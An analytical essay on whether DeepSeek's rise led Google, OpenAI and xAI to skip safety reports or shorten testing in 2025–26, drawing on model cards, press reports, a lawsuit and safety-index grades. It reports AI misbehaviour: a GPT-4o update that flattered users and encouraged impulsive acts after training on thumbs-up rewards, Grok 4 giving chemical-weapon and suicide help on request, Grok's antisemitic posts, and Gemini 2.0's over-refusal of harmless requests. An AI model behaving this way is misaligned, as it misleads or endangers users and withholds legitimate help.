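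The benchmark table in the April card gives a better idea of which companies were close to Google. It compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 scored lower than Gemini on every test for which both had results. The models that beat Gemini were all American: OpenAI's o3-mini on one coding test, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on factual accuracy. The table leaves out price, which was DeepSeek's main advantage, so it doesn't show that Google could ignore DeepSeek. Launch dates don't help much in separating Chinese from American competition, because R1 was nine weeks old when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out and o3-mini was nearly eight.

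None of the published passages connects the memo to the missing card. Brin complained about what Google's products refused to do, and he is not quoted on safety reports or tests for dangerous capabilities. He had given up his daily executive post in 2019, and he wrote the memo to rouse the staff. The memo is therefore good evidence of the mood around the Gemini team, but it does little to explain why any particular document was late.

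The memo more closely matches how Google trained the model. In the June report, Google said that Gemini 2.0 had refused too many harmless requests and that it had trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer. Brin wanted the same thing, although his colleagues may have been working on it before he wrote the memo. Fewer refusals could mean weaker protection, and the finished model did break the rules on images slightly more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 1.8 percentage points. Google's reviewers judged most of the violations flagged in its tests to be false alarms or minor. Automated attempts to extract dangerous content succeeded 24.3 percent of the time, down from 43.5 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On this evidence, Google reduced refusals without making the model more dangerous.

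The order of events also suggests that neither the memo nor R1 started the problem. Google announced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, the month before R1 came out, and by early April 2025 it had still not published a card for any model in that series. DeepSeek can't have caused Google to start neglecting its reports, though it may have given Google a reason to continue.

There is better evidence that Google was in a hurry in general. At the company's annual developer conference in May, its chief executive, Pichai (2025), said in *Google I/O 2025* that Google used to save its best models for the event. Now it was "just as likely to ship our most intelligent model on a Tuesday in March", as it had done with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was "shipping faster than ever". Pichai was boasting to customers and did not name a rival in that passage. But the change he described could easily have delayed a report,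 because staff without a fixed annual date to work towards may not have the paperwork ready when a model is. The hurry probably contributed to the missing card. American competitors are a likelier cause of the hurry than Chinese ones, given Brin's preoccupation with OpenAI and the benchmark results, though no published message from the people who set the launch date confirms this.

### Google's later reports

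Google has since published its model cards much more promptly. It released the card for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day, 18 November 2025, and did the same for Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google promises more information than earlier cards contained. It also published a separate report on the dangerous-capability tests in November, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google was still calling Gemini 3 Pro a "preview", so that label had never prevented it from publishing a card on time.

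Competition had not eased by then, and Gemini 3 was strong enough to alarm OpenAI. If Google could report promptly under that pressure, competition alone does not explain why it failed to do so in March. Google must also have given reporting a low priority, which it later raised, possibly because of the criticism.

The later reports also have gaps. Mowshowitz complained that Google still did not name the outside testers of Gemini 3. For smaller models, Google often relies on tests of larger ones. In the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, it cites the dangerous-capability results for Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning that Flash is less capable. That is reasonable if Flash is in fact less capable, but referring to other models' cards can make basic facts hard to find. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a card from August 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about the model's known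 limitations and acceptable uses.

The record for the newest models is less clear. Google DeepMind lists a model card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026, but that date does not establish when the card was first published. The list has entries as recent as 5 November but no card for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google opened to selected users on 28 October. Google may again have been waiting for a wider release, though in this case most people could not yet use the model.

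## Shorter safety testing at OpenAI and GPT-4.1, April 2025

While journalists were asking Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card, people who tested OpenAI's models were complaining that they had too little time. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave them days for work that had once taken months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and at the end of the month it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. Competition with other American companies and a wish for more users explain these events better than competition from DeepSeek, which other journalists seem to have added when they retold the story.

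### What the testers described

The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers had up to six months with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch. One person testing o3 called the hurry "reckless" and said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

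The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair to OpenAI. GPT-4's testers probably had to invent many methods that o3's testers could reuse. OpenAI had also run its catastrophic-risk tests on an early version of o3 before April, because that version powered deep research. Still, a week is short. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt existing ones or rerun those that failed. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets a minimum of 20 working days for most evaluations. Testers were still short of time in July 2026, which Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) attributed to the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing.

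The Financial Times also reported complaints about what OpenAI tested, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous a model could become if someone fine-tuned it (trained it further on specialised material, for example in biology). It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. In o3-mini's safety report, OpenAI gave a result of this kind for GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time, but not for anything newer. This is a clearer lapse than the short schedule, because OpenAI had promised these tests but doesn't seem to have promised testers any particular number of days.

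The other complaint was that people often tested checkpoints, versions of a model that OpenAI saves while developing it, instead of the version the public would use. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

### OpenAI's reply

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are." OpenAI said that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that no standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and described its methods openly. When another journalist asked about the article a few days later, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety policy and suggested that talk of reduced testing was not very fair.

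Automated testing works well for dangers that OpenAI already knows about. A computer can put thousands of familiar trick questions to a new model overnight, so those tests don't need six months. Automation works less well for abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which people tend to find by using a model for a long time. An example came within two weeks, when OpenAI's automated tests missed the flattery in the ChatGPT update but some of its human testers noticed that something was wrong.

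Testing checkpoints is also easier to defend than the former employee suggested. Outside testers can start sooner if they don't have to wait for the final version. According to its later account of this work, OpenAI has continued to give them early checkpoints, some without the usual safeguards so that testers could see what the model could do. The method is sound as long as the model doesn't gain much ability after the checkpoint, but outsiders have to take the company's word for that.

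OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini is dated 16 April, the day both models launched (OpenAI, 2025). Customers had waited 23 days for the deep research system card. But the testers had complained about how little time they had for testing, and publishing the card promptly did not address that. OpenAI gave no figures of its own for how long they had.

### How DeepSeek entered the story

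The original article seems to have named Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors that put pressure on OpenAI to hurry. The Decoder attributes that list to the newspaper's sources, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names the same three companies. TipRanks' *OpenAI Slammed for Reducing AI Safety Tests and Increasing ‘Weaponisation’ Risks* cites the article in attributing the pressure to American technology giants such as Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Separate outlets would be unlikely to choose the same companies unless the article had named them. None of the three reports mentions DeepSeek.

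Other accounts of the article published the same day mentioned DeepSeek. Investing.com summarised the article, then added that it came amid "heightened competition from new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek". It offered this as background and did not attribute it to the eight sources. Windows Central did much the same, following a sentence about OpenAI's wish to keep its lead with one about new players like DeepSeek.

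On 14 April, ZDNet published an article that survives in a repost, Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). It reported that the sources blamed the hurry on OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of its competitors, all the more so because DeepSeek and others were gaining ground with open-weight models. The clause about DeepSeek may be background the writer added, but most readers would take it as something the testers had said. The article doesn't mention Meta, Google or xAI as competitors.

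TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) appeared two days later. It is plainly a rewrite of the ZDNet article, since it repeats an interview with the same MIT researcher, but it leaves out the Financial Times. It attributes the cut in testing to OpenAI's desire for a competitive edge, "particularly in the face of competition from" developers like DeepSeek, the only competitor it names. Someone who read only this version would conclude that OpenAI's testers blamed China.

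The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI’s Safety Gamble* merged the two versions of the list into "Meta, Google, DeepSeek, and Musk's xAI". Chivers (2025) summarised the article for Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* without naming any competitor.

The article is valuable as evidence because it draws on people involved in the testing. The reference to DeepSeek doesn't have that value, because it was the journalists' own guess about the market. The guess was reasonable, since Altman had said in January that DeepSeek would make OpenAI release products sooner, and managers may well still have had DeepSeek in mind in April.

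Even the original list is only moderately strong evidence. Testers know how many days they had, but they may only be guessing why, and the Financial Times may have added the companies' names to explain what its sources meant by competition. The most direct explanation from a tester that Windows Central quotes attributes the haste to customer demand and doesn't mention a competitor: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster."

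OpenAI had also rushed safety testing before DeepSeek was a serious competitor. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, eight months before R1. According to an earlier report cited by Windows Central, OpenAI gave its safety team little time to test the model and sent out invitations to the launch party before testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. Overall, the testers' evidence suggests that domestic rivalry and customer demand explain the shorter testing better than the race with China does, though it doesn't rule out some pressure from DeepSeek.

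### GPT-4.1 without a safety report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on 14 April. At first, only software developers could use GPT-4.1, through OpenAI's service for building its models into other products. When TechCrunch asked about a safety report, an OpenAI spokesperson said there would be no separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

The spokesperson's description was fair overall, though its accuracy depended on the task. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI called the model "a leading model for coding" and reported that it solved 54.6 percent of a set of real software problems, compared with 49.3 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini and 33.2 percent for GPT-4o. But GPT-4.1 did not reason at length before answering, and it did worse than o3-mini on hard science questions (66.3 against 77.2 percent) and far worse on competition mathematics (48.1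 against 87.3 percent). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored well above it on a test of following instructions. GPT-4.1 probably added little to the risk of a catastrophe, given what stronger models could already do.

OpenAI also had a written basis for the exemption. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that a spokesperson cited a 2023 company post, which reserved priority in safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier." The White House commitments that OpenAI signed in July 2023 had a similar exemption, so OpenAI probably didn't break them by not publishing a report.

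OpenAI's customers still had reason to worry about GPT-4.1. SplxAI, a company that sells security testing, set up a financial-advice chatbot with eleven security rules and ran it on GPT-4o and then GPT-4.1. Over more than 1,000 simulated conversations, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI got better results after rewriting the instructions as OpenAI recommended, but this took its specialists four to five hours. SplxAI has an interest in finding such problems, and a financial chatbot that breaks its rules is not a catastrophic risk. But many businesses were likely to replace GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 without changing their instructions, and OpenAI could have warned them in a short safety report.

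Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was more concerned about how the company changed its standards. OpenAI had reportedly neglected to test fine-tuned models as it had promised, and it dropped that promise from the policy it published on 15 April. Adler wrote on X that people could reasonably disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and that it was better to drop a promise than to leave it in the policy and ignore it. But he wanted OpenAI "to be clearer about having backed off this previous commitment". The same criticism applies to GPT-4.1, since OpenAI explained the missing report only when a journalist asked.

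Competition is a possible but weak explanation for the missing report. OpenAI was preparing to launch o3 two days later, and its safety staff may have had no time for a lesser model. But the company published a report on o3 that same week, and it presented the lack of one for GPT-4.1 as a matter of principle rather than time. No one involved has publicly linked the decision to a rival in the United States or China.

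### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o. The update was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

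The problem came partly from how OpenAI trained the update. In one stage of training, the model answers prompts, and OpenAI scores the answers with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The model then becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

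OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The group seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour tried it too, and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call."

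The New York Times published a more critical account in November 2025. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the findings. The new version, which staff called "HH", won the A/B tests because its users returned to ChatGPT more often. The team responsible for the model's tone tried HH, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway.

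In both accounts, OpenAI put users' reactions ahead of its experts' doubts, but the accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The New York Times reports that the team complained specifically about sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI's managers knew much more about what they were releasing than the company admitted in May.

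In either account, OpenAI released a model that went against its own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Adler told Fortune (2025) that it was "concerning" for OpenAI to have deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted. The update was therefore a lapse in protection, although nobody has reported that OpenAI shortened its usual tests. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later conceded that it had said too little in its release notes.

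### Whether the update needed a rival to explain it

OpenAI would have had a reason to release HH even without competitors, because people who return to ChatGPT every day are more likely to pay for it. Investors had just put $40 billion into the company at a valuation of $300 billion, which they could justify only if the business grew very fast. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the New York Times investigation, emphasise this pressure from investors. The Decoder adds that under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, the share of users who came back each day or week became a key measure of success. A manager judged by that measure would want to release the version that raised it.

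A race to launch is also a poor explanation because OpenAI would have lost little by waiting. The update was a small revision of a year-old product, and the company didn't plan to announce it. If OpenAI had spent another month on the testers' doubts, it would not have lost a launch to a competitor, and users would have kept using the version they already had. With o3, by contrast, each extra week of testing gave customers another week to try another company's newest model.

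Competition may still have made the return rate more important to OpenAI, since people who found ChatGPT unpleasant could switch to another good chatbot. In October 2025 Turley declared an internal "Code Orange", citing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and OpenAI set out to raise daily users by five percent before the end of the year. By then, at least, managers connected user numbers with competition. But that was six months after the update, and Turley did not name the competitors in the warning as The Decoder quotes it. No published message from April shows that OpenAI released HH because it feared losing users to a particular company, American or Chinese.

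As a remedy, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests showed that users liked the model. It could adopt this policy without any competitor's agreement.

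## xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report

xAI launched its most advanced model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. The report it later published is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, whereas OpenAI and Google had each taken about three weeks to publish an overdue report in early 2025. In the meantime, an outside tester found that Grok 4 gave dangerous help to people who simply asked for it. Chinese competition alone can't explain why xAI did less than other American developers. xAI's effort to catch up with American companies and its managers' low regard for safety work are better explanations, although much of the evidence comes from former employees, one of whom is suing the company.

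### The launch of Grok 4

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. Its chatbot, Grok, posts replies on the social network X, which merged with xAI in March 2025. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks there, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that it had been "too eager to please" and that the problem would be fixed. Late that night he presented Grok 4 in an hour-long livestream. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* reports that neither he nor his staff mentioned the previous day's posts, and that users could try the new model immediately.

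An earlier version of Grok wrote the posts, apparently because of its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Willison quoted one instruction telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, though xAI later blamed a different set of instructions. Willison also repeated Ian Bicking's point that a small change to the instructions could not make other companies' models racist. If so, the earlier Grok had few safeguards apart from its instructions.

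After the launch, xAI described related faults in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" joke. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI said it had changed the system prompt to fix both problems. A few days of testing with ordinary questions might well have revealed them.

### The missing report and its critics

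On 17 July, Fortune reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) that xAI had not answered when asked whether a safety report existed or would be published. xAI fell short of the public reporting it had promised in Seoul, but it wasn't abandoning an established practice, because it hadn't published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either.

Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He wrote on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. Hendrycks was in a position to know, but outsiders couldn't tell from his statement what the tests covered or whether xAI had acted on the results.

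The harshest criticism came from researchers at two competitors. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, Barak wrote that he had hesitated to comment because of his employer, "but it's not about competition". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". He acknowledged that OpenAI and Google had problems too, but said they at least tested their models before release and documented the results.

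Both men work for xAI's competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, which gain if customers think Grok is unsafe. But anyone could check their main complaint, that xAI had not published a safety report. Marks went further than the evidence when he wrote that xAI did nothing to assess safety, since Hendrycks had said otherwise and outsiders could not know.

Barak also compared Grok with a Chinese model, writing, "Even DeepSeek R1, which can be easily jailbroken, at least sometimes requires jailbreak." A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. His remark was a quip rather than a measurement, but if it was roughly right, xAI had given its model less protection than DeepSeek had given R1. Pressure to match a Chinese competitor's looser standards would not explain why xAI went below them.

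### What outsiders found

The most detailed early evidence is an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). The post reports tests on 10 and 11 July that used nothing more elaborate than a thin excuse for each request. Grok 4 gave detailed answers about making chemical weapons and illegal drugs, wrote extremist propaganda, and described a method of suicide. Its reasoning summaries often described a request as dangerous or illegal, but it complied anyway.

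The author did not test for hacking or advanced work on biological weapons, check whether the instructions would have worked, or compare Grok 4 systematically with other models. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue page for its cloud customers, partly provides that comparison. In its own evaluations, Microsoft found the model less aligned than others it offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft was selling access to Grok 4, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

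By 15 July, xAI had added filters that blocked some questions about chemical and biological weapons and self-harm. The LessWrong author found the filters rudimentary and reported that every method in the post still worked.

Some readers of the post thought these failures mattered little. One argued that whether AI could one day escape human control depends mainly on how capable it is, and has almost nothing to do with whether it refuses ugly requests. Another reader replied that xAI was relying on safeguards, rather than on the model's ignorance, to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. The reply is convincing as a criticism of xAI, because a company that depends on a safeguard should make sure it works before launch.

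### The report of 20 August

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked as last updated on 20 August, 42 days after the launch. It is seven pages long without its references. The results confirm that the model knew enough to be dangerous. With its safeguards removed for the test, Grok 4 answered 60 to 71 percent of questions correctly on a test of practical virology, depending on the version, while human experts averaged 22.1 percent. It also solved 43 percent of a set of hacking challenges. xAI stressed that such scores measure knowledge and not necessarily risk, and it cited outside testing which found the model weaker than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack.

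With its safeguards in place, the model answered at most 1 percent of the harmful questions in xAI's own collection, even when xAI added jailbreaks. It did less well in other tests, completing 14 percent of harmful tasks that required a series of actions and contradicting its own beliefs on 43 percent of questions that pressured it to lie. xAI ran no tests on radiological or nuclear weapons, reasoning that governments restrict the necessary information and materials. It judged the overall risk low.

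The near-perfect refusal rates are hard to reconcile with what the LessWrong author found in July, but the report describes the versions "now available" to customers. By then xAI had added a refusal policy to the system prompt and filters for biological and chemical weapons, so the figures are little evidence of the protection people had on launch day. They may also overstate how reliably the August version refused, because xAI wrote the questions itself.

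The report also doesn't show whether Hendrycks was right. xAI could have run the tests of dangerous knowledge before the launch, since they didn't depend on the later safeguards, but it didn't say when it ran them. Either it had the results in July and released a model it knew to be expert in virology with weak protections, or it released the model before learning of that expertise.

Google took 34 days to publish its results on the dangerous capabilities of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only about a week less than xAI took for Grok 4. xAI differed more from its competitors in its safeguards at launch and in not saying whether a report was coming.

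European law may be one reason xAI published the report, which specifies that it covers versions available in the EU. In a lawsuit, former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges that in the same month a senior manager misdescribed another model, Grok Code 1, to avoid testing that European rules required, and that Musk had to intervene.

xAI has published reports for later models. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, the company says that it evaluated the model before release. It issued others in November 2025 and April 2026, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) appeared on 12 August 2026, with corrections to several test results five days later.

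### The late safety policy

xAI was also late with the safety policy that the Seoul commitments required by February 2025. It released a draft that month, but Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the draft as largely placeholders. xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, citing the watchdog group The Midas Project.

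xAI's fuller policy, its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August, the same day as the Grok 4 report. It came more than three months after xAI's own deadline and six months after the one the company accepted in Seoul. xAI therefore launched Grok 4 without a finished policy that set out which test results would be bad enough to stop the launch.

xAI has revised the policy since, most recently in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026. Experts who assessed the company's policy that summer, using evidence collected up to 3 June, praised some of its descriptions of risks. But they found that no procedure connected its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, and no one clearly had the authority to stop a release. A threshold without consequences does not restrain a company that is in a hurry.

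### xAI's grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI and regularly grades developers, published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) on 17 July 2025, eight days after xAI released Grok 4. The institute had six experts grade seven companies in six areas, using 33 indicators such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. The experts relied mostly on public documents, along with a survey of the companies, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the areas.

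The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published the following July, used much the same method with seven experts, nine companies and 37 indicators. Scores in both editions run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Country | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
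| Meta | US | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | US | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | China | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | not graded | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | France | not graded | F (0.33) |

The 2025 grades don't take Grok 4 into account, because the experts finished grading on the day it launched. xAI scored slightly higher than Meta overall, but it was the only American company to get an F in risk assessment. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu also got an F in that category.

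A year later xAI had the lowest overall score of any American company and was behind two Chinese ones. Its grade for risk assessment had risen to a D-, probably because it had begun to publish test results. But its grades had dropped from C- to F for governance, from C+ to D for sharing information, and from D+ to F for current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors.

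Part of the fall comes from changes in what the institute measured and what xAI told it. The 2026 edition added indicators for serious incidents and military work. xAI completed the 2025 survey but not the next one, and taking part counts towards the grade for sharing information. The institute acknowledges that because the index depends on disclosure, it is hard to tell whether a company is doing little about safety or just not disclosing what it does.

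Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of its experts share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

Comparisons with Chinese companies need the most caution. In 2025 the institute called its method "rather Western-centric" because it rewards companies for regulating themselves and publishing a lot. Chinese developers have less reason to do either, since they work under binding rules on generative AI, and the language barrier may have hidden some of what they do publish. In 2026 the institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese regulation, which may have helped the Chinese companies' grades. It attributed those grades largely to the regulatory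 environment and not to the companies' leadership on safety. The index is therefore poor evidence that Zhipu is safer than xAI, but better evidence about how American companies compare.

### What an outlying case can show

A case that differs from similar ones can help to rule out a cause. Suppose a new restaurant takes customers from the four others on its street. Three of them keep their kitchens clean, and the fourth stops cleaning. The new restaurant can't fully explain the dirty kitchen, because the other three lost customers too. Something about the fourth must have made the difference, such as a shortage of cash or an owner who doesn't care about hygiene.

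Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all faced competition from DeepSeek, yet the American companies' scores in 2026 ranged from 0.65 to 2.66. Companies under that pressure could evidently do much better than xAI did.

Chinese competition may still have played a part. xAI was already careless, and DeepSeek might have made it more so. DeepSeek might also have made xAI and its peers all slightly less careful, and comparing them with one another would not reveal an effect they shared. xAI's record can explain why it was worse than its peers, but it can't show whether those peers would have been more careful without DeepSeek.

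The American companies also all faced competition from one another, so that competition alone doesn't explain xAI's record any better. But they held different positions in it, which can explain why they behaved differently. The same argument would work for China if xAI had been unusually exposed to competition from DeepSeek, but there is little sign of that in xAI's product. DeepSeek attracted users with low prices and open weights, whereas xAI sold access to Grok 4 and charged $300 a month for the strongest version.

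### Catching up with OpenAI and Google

xAI entered the market late. In June 2024, when it had about 100 employees, Fortune (2024) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had been in business for years. Kim had joined that April, when there were only about thirty staff. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed in June 2026, describes a company trying to speed up Grok's development "to catch up with competitors" while keeping its staff small.

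The complaint blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and Kim's supervisor. It alleges that Ba resisted adding safeguards to Grok 4 in July 2025, against the advice of Kim and others, and indicated a month later that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one. According to Kim, Ba wanted xAI to be the first company to build superintelligence, regardless of the consequences. If this account is accurate, it is close to direct evidence that the wish to win weakened xAI's safeguards.

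Kim's claims are still only allegations. He is seeking damages for being fired in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his safety concerns to the company's leaders. *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reported that xAI and its new owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to Reuters, and that Kim had just become president of the Center for AI Safety. He therefore has a financial and a professional interest in how people see xAI's safety record.

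Another former employee independently described the same struggle, telling The Verge in February 2026 that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and had never managed a leap beyond what "OpenAI or Anthropic or other companies had released", as quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*. Both named rivals are American, and Axios also described xAI as racing them in a July 2025 report. Musk had a personal quarrel with OpenAI too, which he had helped found and left after a power struggle. In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of hiring at least eight xAI employees to get at xAI's secrets, according to Bloomberg's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025).

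This makes American companies the likelier source of the pressure on xAI, but no published evidence shows that xAI chose Grok 4's release date in response to a particular launch. Google had made the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available three weeks earlier, but the timing may be a coincidence.

Being behind also explains some of xAI's lapses better than others. A company in a hurry may well skip weeks of safety training, but publishing the results of tests it has already run takes very little time. xAI published them for later models even though, by the former employee's account, it was still behind. Managers' views about what was worth doing seem to explain the missing report better than lack of time does.

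### Safety staff and Musk's views on restrictions

xAI does seem to have had few people working on safety. Kim says that he complained about this in December 2024, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". But lack of money or people can't be the reason. By Kim's account, xAI grew from about thirty employees to thousands of workers, many of them producing training data. A company that could hire on that scale could have hired more safety researchers, so the small staff is itself a sign of its priorities.

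Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that Ba was responsible for safety as well as research at xAI, that he was leaving, and that half of the company's twelve founders had now left. Kim alleges that Ba had called AI safety "useless" and had said in the autumn of 2024 that "AI will kill us all anyway".

Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, but he also wanted Grok to be "anti-woke", and Fortune (2025) reported that he connected its relative lack of guardrails with being "maximally truth-seeking". A second former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. The first claim can't be literally true, since xAI was by then testing its models and publishing results. Musk replied to such criticism by saying that safety was everyone's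 job at the company. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that he attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution".

Kim's complaint is more favorable to Musk. It says that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored his instructions. This account helps Kim, who presents himself as defending company policy against a rogue manager. But the complaint also attributes the antisemitic posts to clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias in the model, and mentions that Musk wanted Grok to reject anything he saw as "woke".

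Both accounts could be true, because someone can want a model tested for its ability to help make a biological weapon and still object to rules about offensive speech. Musk's views would then explain the loose limits on what Grok says, and perhaps the instructions behind the posts of 8 July. They explain the missing report less well, because publishing test results doesn't censor anyone, and xAI does publish its system prompts.

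The dates in Kim's account also suggest that DeepSeek was not the original cause. Ba's alleged remark about AI killing everyone and Kim's first complaint about safety resources both date from 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 may have made xAI's managers more impatient, but by Kim's account they were already neglecting safety.

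## OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model, summer 2025

Two days after xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, saying it needed time for more safety tests. Chinese companies were taking the lead in open-weight models that month, so if Chinese competition pushes American developers to cut their testing, it should have done so here. Instead, OpenAI delayed the model twice, and before releasing it on 5 August 2025 it tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. But the company also cited Chinese models as evidence that releasing its own would add little risk.

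### Why OpenAI returned to open weights

OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman said that the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. But in the same answer, quoted by Willison (2025), he added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that a new strategy was "not our current highest priority". OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said only that the company might release older models that were no longer state of the art, according to Pastor's *Faced With the Rise of DeepSeek*.

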